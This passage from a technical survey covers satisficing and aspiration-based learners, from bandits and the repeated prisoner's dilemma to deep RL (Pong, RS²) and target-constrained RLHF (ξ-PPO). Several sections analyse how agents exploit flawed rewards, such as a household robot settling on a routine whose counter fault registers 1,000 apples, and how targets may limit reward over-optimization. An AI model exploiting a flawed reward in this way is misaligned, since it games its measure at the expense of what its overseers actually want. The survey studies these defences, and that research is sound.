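Only the best arm exceeds the halfway level, so satisficing and maximizing coincide there, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved earlier that even the ordinary regret of RS stays finite. But a designer would normally have to know the averages of the two best arms to set this level. The good result shows how useful that knowledge is, but it is little evidence of how RS would compare with a maximizer that had the same information.

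### Saving on search, not on reward

In these methods, the level limits how much the agent searches but not how much reward it collects. In the first example, an agent that always pulls the 0.9 arm has a satisficing regret of zero, just like one that always pulls the 0.7 arm. Exceeding the level carries no penalty, although Michel and colleagues write that there is "no benefit in overfulfilling" it. Their simplest learner even favors the arm with the highest observed average, and SELECT finds its candidates by running a maximizer.

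A maximizer can therefore have low satisficing regret. One that explored as little as the Lai–Robbins result allows would pull the 0.5 arm about 170 times in a million steps, for a satisficing regret of about 17, which is below the bound of 22.3 guaranteed for the simple satisficing learner. The maximizer's regret would exceed 22.3 only after more than 50 million steps.

To discourage overshooting, a designer would have to penalize distance from the level in both directions. The 0.9 arm would then be the worst choice, with a penalty of 0.3 per pull. If the designer instead measured the distance from the level to a lottery's average reward, the best choice would be to toss a coin between the 0.5 and 0.7 arms, as SatisfIA's planner might.

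Searching less can offer some protection against a flawed reward. Suppose an agent has an endless supply of arms with average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one arm in 1,000 appears to pay 1 because of a flaw in the reward. If the agent settles for the first arm worth at least 0.6, it has about a 0.25% chance of choosing a flawed arm. At a level of 0.99, that chance rises to about 9%. A maximizer that kept searching would eventually find a flawed arm. A level of 0.6 would offer no protection if the agent had only a short list of arms and tried them all before choosing the one with the highest observed average.

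## Aspirations that adjust with experience

A bandit learner with a fixed aspiration level never settles on an arm if no arm can reach that level. One remedy is to adjust the level with experience. Economists and sociologists have for decades studied learners that do this, mostly as models of people who play the same game repeatedly.

After each step, the learner compares its payoff r with its aspiration A. If the payoff is at least A, it repeats the action. Otherwise it switches with some probability, which is usually higher when the shortfall is larger. Then it moves its aspiration toward the payoff:

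A ← (1 − h) · A + h · r.

The number h, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the aspiration A moves toward the payoff. If A is 2 and the payoff is 5, A rises to 2.3 when h = 0.1 and to 5 when h = 1, but it never changes when h = 0.

### The Bush–Mosteller rule

Many of these learners don't switch outright but change the probability of each action, by a rule that goes back to a 1955 model by Bush and Mosteller. The learner converts the gap between payoff and aspiration into a stimulus s between −1 and 1. If q is the probability of the action it has just taken, the update is

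q ← q + (1 − q) · s if s is positive or zero,

q ← q + q · s if s is negative.

With two actions, the other action gets the remaining probability. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2010) uses s = tanh[β(r − A)], where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and β sets how strongly the learner responds. Suppose a learner with an aspiration of A = 2 takes an action that had a probability of 0.5 and gets a reward of r = 3. The action's probability rises to 0.998 if β = 3, but only to 0.6 if β = 0.2.

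### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing only its own action.

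Now suppose both players have a fixed aspiration of 2 and always switch actions after a payoff below it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so both repeat it. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so both switch to cooperating in the next round. If only one player cooperates, it gets 0 and switches to defecting, while the defector gets 5 and keeps defecting. Both then defect in the second round and cooperate from the third round on. Any fixed aspiration between 1 and 3 has this effect. The players don't need to know the payoffs in advance, or even that there is another player.

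If the aspirations move, their speed matters. The table shows two pairs of players whose aspirations move, starting from a first round in which only the first player cooperates. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. The aspirations listed for each round are the ones the players compare with that round's payoffs.

| Round | Actions, h = 0.1 | Aspirations, h = 0.1 | Actions, h = 1 | Aspirations, h = 1 |
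|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 2, 2 | C, D | 2, 2 |
| 2 | D, D | 1.8, 2.3 | D, D | 0, 5 |
| 3 | C, C | 1.72, 2.17 | D, C | 1, 1 |
| 4 | C, C | 1.85, 2.25 | D, D | 5, 0 |
| 5 | C, C | 1.96, 2.33 | C, D | 1, 1 |

The slow pair cooperates from the third round on, and both aspirations climb toward 3 without passing it. In the fast pair, the 1 from mutual defection satisfies the player who has just received 0 but not the player who has just received 5. Only one of them switches at a time, so they cycle forever without both cooperating in the same round, and each averages 1.75 per round instead of 3.

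Masuda and Nakamura simulated pairs of learners with different values of β and h. Cooperation was common when β was above about 2.7 and h was low to intermediate. This pattern appeared within 100 rounds and largely held when players took the wrong action 10% of the time. When aspirations adjusted very slowly, with h below about 0.03, they did not settle within 1,000 rounds, so the outcome depended on where they started. If a player's aspiration starts far above 3, even mutual cooperation falls short of it for a long time, whereas mutual defection is enough to meet an aspiration that starts below 1.

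### Escaping mutual defection by luck

In a 2002 model by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, players respond more weakly because the stimulus is the gap between payoff and aspiration, divided by the largest possible gap and multiplied by a learning rate below 1. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated the model with aspirations fixed at 2 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

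In this game, the average pushes toward and away from cooperation balance when each player cooperates with probability 0.37, so both cooperate in only 13% of rounds. A pair can leave this state through a lucky run of mutual cooperation, because each success makes the next one more likely. Raising the probability from 0.37 to above 0.9 takes seven successes in a row at a learning rate of 0.5, and 59 at a rate of 1/16.

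In the simulations, nearly all pairs at the higher rate were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At the lower rate, their probability of cooperating was still close to 0.37 after more than 2 million rounds. Both kinds of pair are guaranteed to eventually cooperate with probability 1, but this has little practical value for slow learners. Flache and Macy (2002) call the escape by chance "stochastic collusion" and find that another standard learning model, by Roth and Erev, also predicts it.

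The guarantee also assumes that players never take an action by mistake. Even when they make only one mistake per 1,000 rounds, cooperation repeatedly breaks down, and slow learners take a long time to restore it.

Aspirations that are too low cause more lasting damage. With an aspiration of 0.5, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the players. When Izquierdo and colleagues started pairs at a cooperation probability of 0.9, about 70% locked into cooperation and 30% into defection. If players sometimes make mistakes, mutual defection is more durable than mutual cooperation. When one player defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, the defector gets a satisfying 4 and the cooperator a disappointing 0, so both become more likely to defect. A mistaken cooperation during mutual defection produces the same two payoffs and has the same effect.

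### When cooperation is guaranteed

In *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) modelled two players who switch actions only after a disappointing payoff, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The players' aspirations follow past payoffs and are subject to occasional random shocks. The paper proves that if the aspirations move slowly enough and the shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time, from any starting point. The result covers the prisoner's dilemma as well as games of coordination and common interest.

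A rough explanation is that shocks disturb mutual defection more than they disturb mutual cooperation. Suppose h = 0.01 and both players defect with aspirations of 1. A shock raises one player's aspiration to 1.1. That player is now disappointed and eventually tries cooperating. It gets 0, but the other player gets 5, which raises the other's aspiration to 1.04. Mutual defection now disappoints both, so they may happen to switch to cooperation together, after which they have no reason to go back. A similar shock during mutual cooperation may also lead to defection, but both aspirations are still close to 3, so a payoff of 1 disappoints both players badly and they soon switch again.

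The proof relies on inertia, meaning that a player always has some chance of repeating an action that disappointed it. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that Macy and Flache's model has no inertia, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The way aspirations adjust also affects the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), players keep their aspirations fixed over many rounds, then adjust them according to the average payoff. Two kinds of outcome are stable under this rule. In the first, neither player can do better without the other doing worse. The second is a "protected" Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can hurt the other by changing its action. Mutual defection is protected because a player who switches to cooperating raises the other's payoff from 1 to 5. Some starting aspirations therefore lead to lasting cooperation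 and others to lasting defection.

### More players and more actions

Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining*, extended the approach to N agents that each divide M units between a selfish goal and a group goal. If agent i gives uᵢ units to the group, its reward is

Rᵢ = [ (1/N) · Σ uⱼ − k · uᵢ ] / [ M · (1 − k) ],

where k is between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all agents give everything, and 0 if nobody gives anything. With three agents, two units each and k = 0.5, an agent that gives nothing while the others give everything gets 4/3. One that gives everything alone gets −1/3.

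An agent repeats its action if the reward meets its aspiration and otherwise picks an action at random. In most tests, aspirations moved toward the reward by 1% per step. They started above the reward for full cooperation, so at first every agent kept trying new actions. As the aspirations fell, full cooperation was usually the first outcome that satisfied everyone.

Pairs of satisficing agents kept a fairly high average reward even when each agent had 20 units to divide. Q-learning agents mostly learned to give nothing. But the satisficing agents did worse in larger groups, and with around ten agents their average reward approached 0.5, the reward for random choices. Full cooperation requires all agents to pick the same action in the same round. Two agents with one unit each cooperate fully by chance in one round out of four, but eight agents with three units each do so in only one out of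 65,536.

An agent whose aspiration falls could become an easy target for selfish ones. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that if all the others give nothing, and the agent's aspiration starts at 0 or above, the agent also learns to give nothing with probability at least

1 − [ M/(M + 1) ]^T, where T is at least log((M − 1)/M) / log λ − 1.

Here λ is 1 − h. With ten units, the guarantee is about 60% for λ = 0.99 and more than 99.99% for λ = 0.999. The stronger guarantee takes about ten times as long to reach.

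Recent work shows that adding an aspiration to a learning rule does not by itself favor cooperation. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) studies agents that observe only their own payoffs, with some noise. All payoffs are positive, and each payoff raises the probability of the action that produced it. The increase is proportional to the payoff u if u reaches the aspiration A. Otherwise it is proportional to u − ζ · (A − u), but never less than a small positive amount. With ζ = 0.5, a payoff of 1 reinforces an action half as much when the aspiration is 2 as when it is 1. The aspirations follow average payoffs and change more slowly than the action probabilities.

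The theorem covers weakly acyclic games. In these games, players can reach a Nash equilibrium from any combination of actions by changing actions one player at a time, with each change improving that player's payoff. If the steps and the noise are small enough, the agents spend almost all their time at such equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma is weakly acyclic, and adding 1 to every payoff makes them all positive, so the theorem applies. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, so these agents should end up defecting, whereas the agents of Karandikar and colleagues cooperate. This is because a disappointing payoff only slows the reinforcement of an action and never drives these agents away from it. Settling at an equilibrium is more useful in tasks such as load balancing, which Chasparis also simulated.

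*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) compares ways in which players in a population change their actions. In its model, cooperation never exceeds one half when players compare themselves with others and imitate them. The paper proves that a rule with one fixed aspiration for all players belongs to a different class, in which players are less likely to switch actions the more they themselves earn. The limit doesn't apply to such a rule, though this alone doesn't guarantee more cooperation.

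### A single learner can become a maximizer

In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, Borgers and Sarin (2000) found that, without other players, a moving aspiration can help a learner reach the best option but often isn't enough. For example, if the best option always gives a reward of 0.8, that reward is always below a fixed aspiration of 1, but a learner whose aspiration falls can settle on the option.

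The drawback is probability matching, in which the learner chooses an option as often as that option turns out to be the best. Suppose exactly one of two levers pays 1 in each round, and it is the left one 70% of the time. Always pulling the left lever would earn 0.7 per round. Suppose also that a Bush–Mosteller learner has an aspiration of 0.5 and stimuli proportional to the gap between payoff and aspiration. Whenever the left lever is the paying one, the learner becomes more likely to pull it, either because it pulled left and got more than its aspiration or because it pulled right and got less. The opposite happens when the right lever is the paying one. These changes balance when the learner pulls left 70% of the time, which earns only 0.58 per round. If the aspiration follows the average payoff instead, the same calculation gives about 68%, so the learner still doesn't maximize. *Probability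 Matching and Reinforcement Learning* (Rivas, 2011) proves that with slow enough learning, the choice probabilities themselves can settle at matching, not just the long-run frequencies.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, describe a learner that does find the best option. It gives each option the score

n · (average payoff − A),

where n is the number of times it has tried the option, and chooses the highest score. Untried options score 0. With a fixed aspiration this is the RS rule from the previous section, because dividing every score by the total number of trials doesn't change which is highest.

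The aspiration follows a "realistic but ambitious" rule. The realistic part moves it toward the best average payoff of any option so far:

A ← α · A + (1 − α) · (best average so far).

The ambitious part occasionally sets the aspiration a fixed amount above that best average. These jumps become rarer and rarer but never stop.

Suppose a learner has three options that always give rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It starts with an aspiration of 0.4 and happens to try the 0.5 option first. That option's score is positive, so under the realistic rule alone the learner would stay with it forever while its aspiration gradually rose to 0.5. But a jump of 0.1 raises the aspiration to 0.6 and makes the score negative, so the learner tries another option, perhaps the 0.7 one. The next jump, to 0.8, leads it to the 0.9 option. Later jumps raise the aspiration above every option's reward and may briefly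 send the learner back to the other two, but it spends a shrinking share of its time on them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that, with probability 1, the share of steps on which the learner picks an option with the highest expected payoff approaches 100%. This holds for any starting aspiration, as long as there are finitely many options and their payoff distributions have finite variance and don't change. The learner doesn't need to know the distributions.

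Jumps are unnecessary if the aspiration starts high enough. The designer can then make the probability of success as close to 1 as desired, but not equal to 1, and how high the aspiration must start depends on the payoffs, which are unknown. The aspiration must also fall over time, or the learner will keep dividing its time among all the options, as RS does when its aspiration level is too high.

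The theorem covers only the long run and doesn't limit how much reward the learner loses along the way. It also doesn't apply when there are infinitely many unrelated options, because a learner with a high aspiration would keep trying new ones.

### Aspirations inside the reward

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used aspirations to help ordinary Q-learning agents maximize reward. Their agents learn from a weighted sum of three terms: the reward, the reward minus the current estimate Q(s, a), and a comparison of the reward with an aspiration level. The researchers searched for the weights that led to the most actual reward over an agent's lifetime.

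The comparison encourages exploration. Suppose an agent's estimates start at 0, its aspiration is 0.1, and most cells of a maze give no reward. Each visit to an empty cell then counts as −0.1, so unvisited cells look better. In simulations, agents with the added terms learned faster and collected more reward than standard ones, especially when rewards were rare or changed over time. They were also what the researchers call less "happy", meaning that the combined reward they experienced was lower. They performed worse when the aspiration was too high, and the added terms didn't help when the options were very similar.

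### When success raises the aspiration

The prisoner's dilemma also shows that a learner whose aspiration can rise can stop being satisfied with mutual cooperation. Suppose the other player always cooperates, so that cooperating pays 3 and defecting pays 5. A learner with a fixed aspiration of 2 is satisfied with either. If it changes its action only when it makes a mistake, it spends about half its time on each and averages 4. With h = 0.3, a learner used to mutual cooperation has an aspiration of 3. One mistaken defection pays 5 and raises the aspiration to 3.6, so the payoff from cooperating is no longer good enough. In simulations by Masuda and Nakamura, such a learner earned more than 4.5 per round against an unconditional cooperator, close to the maximum of 5.

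Under the realistic-but-ambitious rule, a learner never stops searching, so it loses the protection that settling early gives against a flawed reward. A household robot that already brings the 21 apples its family wants would keep trying other shopping routines. If one of them triggers a fault that makes the counter register 1,000 apples, the robot will eventually choose that routine almost every time.

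A designer could let the aspiration fall when it proves unattainable but never rise above the original request. The robot would then stop searching once it could bring 21 apples. If it came across the faulty count, though, it would still have no reason to reject it.

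## From gridworlds to deep reinforcement learning

A planner that can list every state can calculate exactly which returns are attainable. In a large environment, an agent has to estimate them, usually with a neural network. An agent with a target depends more on the accuracy of those estimates than a maximizer does.

### Errors that a maximizer can ignore

Suppose an agent has one choice left, between actions worth 4 and 8, and its target is 6. It should take each action half the time. If its network overestimates both values by 1, as 5 and 9, the agent takes the better action with probability (6 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 1/4 and averages 5, so it misses the target by exactly the size of the error. A maximizer with the same network still takes the action worth 8. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, with estimates of 5 and 7, the agent would take each action half the time and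 average 6.

In a longer task, inconsistencies between successive estimates add up. Under aspiration rescaling, each step adds to the total error the average gap between the estimated value of the chosen action and the sum of the reward and the estimated value of the next state. If all estimates before the end of the episode are too high by 1, the gap appears only at the last step, and the total error is 1. If the network instead overestimates the reward of every step by 0.1, the gaps add up to 10 over 100 steps, so an agent aiming for 50 averages 40. The maximizer is again unaffected, because the error raises the estimates for all actions by the same amount.

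Hard updates limit this damage because the agent subtracts the rewards it actually receives from its target, so any shortfall stays in the remaining target and can be made up later. As long as the target stays within reach, the agent misses it by only roughly the error at the last step. This fits the results in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, where hard updates did better than rescaling while the value estimates were poor.

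### Learning how low the return can go

The lower end of the feasibility interval is the return of the worst possible policy. A planner can calculate this without doing any harm, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have to practice getting low returns. The shopping robot could do this by staying at home, but an agent that controls a power grid, with the electricity supplied as its return, would have to cause blackouts. Training in a simulator avoids the damage but introduces simulation errors.

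Q-learning can, in principle, learn the values of one policy from data that another policy collected, so nobody has to run the minimizer. But the estimates would be accurate only if the data included the harmful actions. A maximizer also tends to try actions it overvalues, which corrects its estimates. An agent that never runs its minimizing policy doesn't get this correction, so errors in that policy's values would last longer.

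It is safer to learn the values of moderate reference policies that people are willing to run. When the method of Dima and colleagues uses a single measure, one of the two reference policies must fall short of the target, but it needn't be by much. Safety criteria that cover the rest of the episode would require another round of learning, because they depend on the agent's own later choices.

### Loops, long tasks and hidden states

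Adding the time to the state removes loops, but it multiplies the number of states by the number of steps. A robot with 10,000 possible situations and 1,000 steps has 10 million states. A network doesn't need a table of these states, but it still has to learn how the range of attainable returns narrows as time runs out.

The planner also assumes that the agent can observe the state. Suppose a robot has to order apples from a shop that has either 10 or 2 in stock, with equal probability, and the robot can't tell which. To average three apples, it should order four, since it will get four half the time and two otherwise. The robot can work this out by treating its belief (the probabilities it assigns to the possible states) as the state. The guarantee then still holds, but the number of beliefs can grow very quickly. If each step has two possible observations, a 20-step episode has more than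 a million possible observation sequences, each of which may lead to a different belief.

Other goal-directed agents have the same problem. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) starts from a general framework in which the agent decides which goal to pursue and when to declare it finished. The framework assumes that each observation contains everything relevant about the past. Murphy drops this assumption by giving the agent an internal belief state.

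### The extremes of a learned model

An agent could learn a world model and plan with it, but errors in the model can distort the agent's behavior even if it never tries to exploit them. Suppose an action takes a robot to one of two markets with equal probability. The robot can buy up to 10 apples at either, but its model wrongly predicts that it can buy up to 1,000 at the second. If the target is 5, the robot should aim for 5 at both markets. With the faulty model, the action's feasibility interval runs from 0 to 505, and the target lies about 1% of the way up. The robot therefore aims for 0.1 apples at the first market and 9.9 at the second. It still averages 5, but it buys nearly the minimum at the first market and nearly the maximum at the second.

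Errors like this are likely because the ends of the interval come from extreme policies, and a model trained on ordinary behavior has little data about them. Moderate reference policies would help here too. Dima and colleagues also suggest that an agent with an imperfect model could favor actions that help it learn about the environment. That would give it a reason to seek out unfamiliar situations, which conflicts with staying close to a default policy.

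Some safety criteria are harder to learn than others. The variance of the return and the distance from a default policy require only averages over the possible next states, so an agent can learn them from samples, much as it learns action values. The disordering potential also requires the transition probabilities, which are very hard to estimate when the states are camera images. It would also depend on irrelevant detail. A flickering screen with 1,000 pixels, each randomly on or off, adds 1,000 bits of disorder per step, whereas the control room with eight switches had only 3 bits. The designer would need a model that leaves out the flicker but keeps the switches.

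### Pong scores on request

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested DηN, their agent that tracks its remaining target, on the Atari game Pong. A player scores a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. The agent's reward is 1 when it scores and −1 when its opponent does, so to reach a negative target it has to let the opponent score. The researchers repeated the training 12 times and asked each trained agent for seven different discounted returns:

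| Requested return | Average return | Average distance from the request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

For every target except 4, the average miss is smaller than the value of a single point at the end of the episode, about 0.32 after discounting. The researchers believe the agent failed at 4 because it had too little training data with such high returns. High returns are also harder to produce, because the agent has to beat the opponent to score but can concede a point just by missing the ball.

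To get these results, the researchers had to shorten the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. The agent acts 15 times per second with a discount factor of 0.997, so a point scored after one minute changes the return by only 0.07, and the agent has little control over its return from then on. For a point scored after 30 minutes to change the return by 0.32, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99996, and the agent would need accurate estimates over 27,000 steps.

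The agent also needed practice with many different remaining targets. Random starting targets provided enough variety in the 16-step gridworld episodes, but probably not in Pong, where an episode has 375 steps. The researchers solved this with "stock editing". The game doesn't depend on the agent's target, so a recorded move is valid for any target. Before each training update, they replaced the remaining targets in the recorded data with the ones that would have followed from a different, randomly chosen starting target. For example, a point the agent scored when it needed three more can also serve as an example of scoring when it needed only one. Without stock editing, they could not reproduce the results.

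The newer agents that track a stock have no target return, and return-conditioned transformers follow theirs with very uneven accuracy.

### A target that only guides exploration

Risk-sensitive satisficing, the bandit rule that weights each arm's surplus or shortfall by its share of the trials, also has a deep-learning version, called RS². Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi describe it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*. The agent is a DQN that explores more when its recent returns are further below the target. If T is the target for a whole episode, the agent's aspiration in state s is

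β · T + (1 − β) · max over a of Q(s, a), where β = (T − recent average return)/T,

with β limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 195, recent episodes averaged 150, and the best action in the current state has an estimated value of 100. Then β is 0.23 and the aspiration is about 122. No action is good enough, so the agent explores. Once its recent average reaches 195, β is 0 and the aspiration equals the highest estimated value, so the agent favors the action with that value.

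The bandit rule also uses the number of times the agent has tried each action. In a large environment the agent rarely sees the same state twice, so RS² estimates this number from similar states. It keeps three typical states for each action and gives the action's count more weight when the current state resembles them.

The researchers tested RS² on two tasks and averaged the results over 100 simulations of each. In CartPole, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart and gets a reward of 1 for each step, up to a total of 200. The target was 195. In the Pyramid task, the agent has to find the one rewarding end state among 49, and the target was the full reward of 1. In CartPole, RS² had higher returns than both a standard DQN and a DQN with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and it improved faster early in training. It also beat both in Pyramid when the reward was hard to reach. Its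 average return in that case reached 0.8 after about 100,000 episodes, while the DQN with the bonus took about 200,000 to reach the same level.

These results show that a target can speed up exploration, but not that the agent will stop at a moderate return. Both targets were at or near the maximum, and the underlying DQN still learns the values of a maximizing policy. With a target of 100 in CartPole, RS² would explore less once it averaged 100, but nothing in the algorithm would make it let the pole fall. In the latest analysis of the rule, Shinriki and colleagues test it only on bandits.

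### Handing targets down a hierarchy

Standard reinforcement learning struggles with long tasks, so hierarchical reinforcement learning divides them into shorter subtasks. In the common version described in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), each subtask has its own policy and a condition that ends it.

Heitzig, jossoliver and colleagues (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, propose a hierarchy for SatisfIA's agents. The higher level would choose a subtask and pass its goal to the lower level as an aspiration set. For example, a robot with a week of household chores might set its shopping routine the goal of buying 19 to 23 apples for at most €10, and the routine would choose the individual steps. Each level would then plan over far fewer steps than the whole task contains.

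Dima and colleagues point out that such aspirations can arise even when the overall goal is to maximize something. The top level could maximize and set targets for the lower levels, but the system as a whole would still be a maximizer.

The proposal is a short sketch and a two-level diagram, with no algorithm or proof. The guarantee for a single level doesn't automatically extend to a hierarchy. Suppose the shopping routine meets a target of 20 apples on average by bringing home 40 or none with equal probability. If the next subtask is to bake a pie that needs 10 apples, that subtask will fail half the time. The higher level would have to predict how the number of apples varies, as well as when and where the shopping trip ends. All of this depends on how the lower level uses its freedom in choosing actions.

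### A decision rule outside the network

SatisfIA's researchers want a hand-written decision rule so that training can't turn a very capable agent into a maximizer. Their proposed agent would use a world model, which may be learned, to predict the consequences of actions, and a separate, fixed rule to choose an action. This rules out designs in which a single trained network represents the policy, including the Decision Transformer, although a Decision Transformer does accept a target return.

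Even with a fixed rule, what the agent does depends considerably on the learned part. In the example above, the rule was correct, but the network overvalued both actions by 1, so the agent took the better action only half as often as it should have. If the world model fails to predict that a plan is harmful, a rule that relies on its predictions can't avoid the harm.

Most current language-model agents have no such separation. *LCO* (2026) formally describes such an agent as a language model that receives the user's instruction and the latest observation at each step and outputs an action. *Gubernaut* (2026) calls a typical commercial agent "a single stochastic generator wrapped in a loop". A user can ask such an agent for about 21 apples, but the agent does not explicitly calculate which totals are feasible or guarantee anything about the average.

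*Gubernaut* adds a hard-coded controller to the language model, which is a step toward the separation that SatisfIA aims for. However, the controller regulates the conversation, for example when it turns hostile or the model repeats itself, not the return from a task. *LCO* addresses agents that use feedback to improve their task performance at the expense of safety. It formalizes the remedy as optimizing a proxy reward with a penalty for side effects, so the agent remains a maximizer.

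A design closer to SatisfIA's hypothesis would have a language model propose actions and predict their results, and leave the choice to fixed code. Errors in those predictions could make the average return miss the target, and the code could choose only from the actions the model proposed.

### Language models trained to hit a target

No published language-model agent appears to work toward a target return in a task with many steps. The closest method trains a model to write single replies. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. Formally, each piece of text that the model adds is an action, but the environment only appends it.

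The rewards were two automatic scores, one for similarity to the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent. When the researchers trained the model to maximize either score, other measures of text quality improved at first and then got worse. They estimated the pair of scores at which quality peaked and used those scores as targets.

Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while requiring each average score to equal its target. During training, the weight on each score rises when the score is below its target and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Like SatisfIA's planner, the method combines an exact target for an expected value with a secondary criterion, here the distance from a default policy. Unlike the planner, it minimizes that distance as far as it can,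 which SatisfIA advises against, and its decision rule is the trained network itself.

ξ-PPO approximately hit both targets and ended with better text quality than ordinary maximization. It also did slightly better than a version that required the scores to be *at least* as high as the targets, possibly because that version overshot the target for intent. A simpler method, which only penalized the squared distance from the targets, did worse than both. The choice of target mattered too. When the researchers raised the targets by 10%, the model again optimized the scores past the point where they were useful. When they lowered them by 10%, quality improved faster at first but leveled off sooner.

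Here too, the value estimates were inaccurate early in training, so a score could wrongly appear to be above or below its target and receive the wrong weight. The researchers replaced these estimates with the sum of the rewards the model actually received in the rest of the episode.

The experiment is direct evidence that a target can keep a model from exploiting a flawed reward, but it used a small model and automatic measures of quality instead of human ratings. Finding the right targets required access to those measures and 10 training runs. A later variant searched for the targets during a single run of twice the usual length. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with a reward model based on a language model. The paper estimates the target several times and uses the most conservative result.
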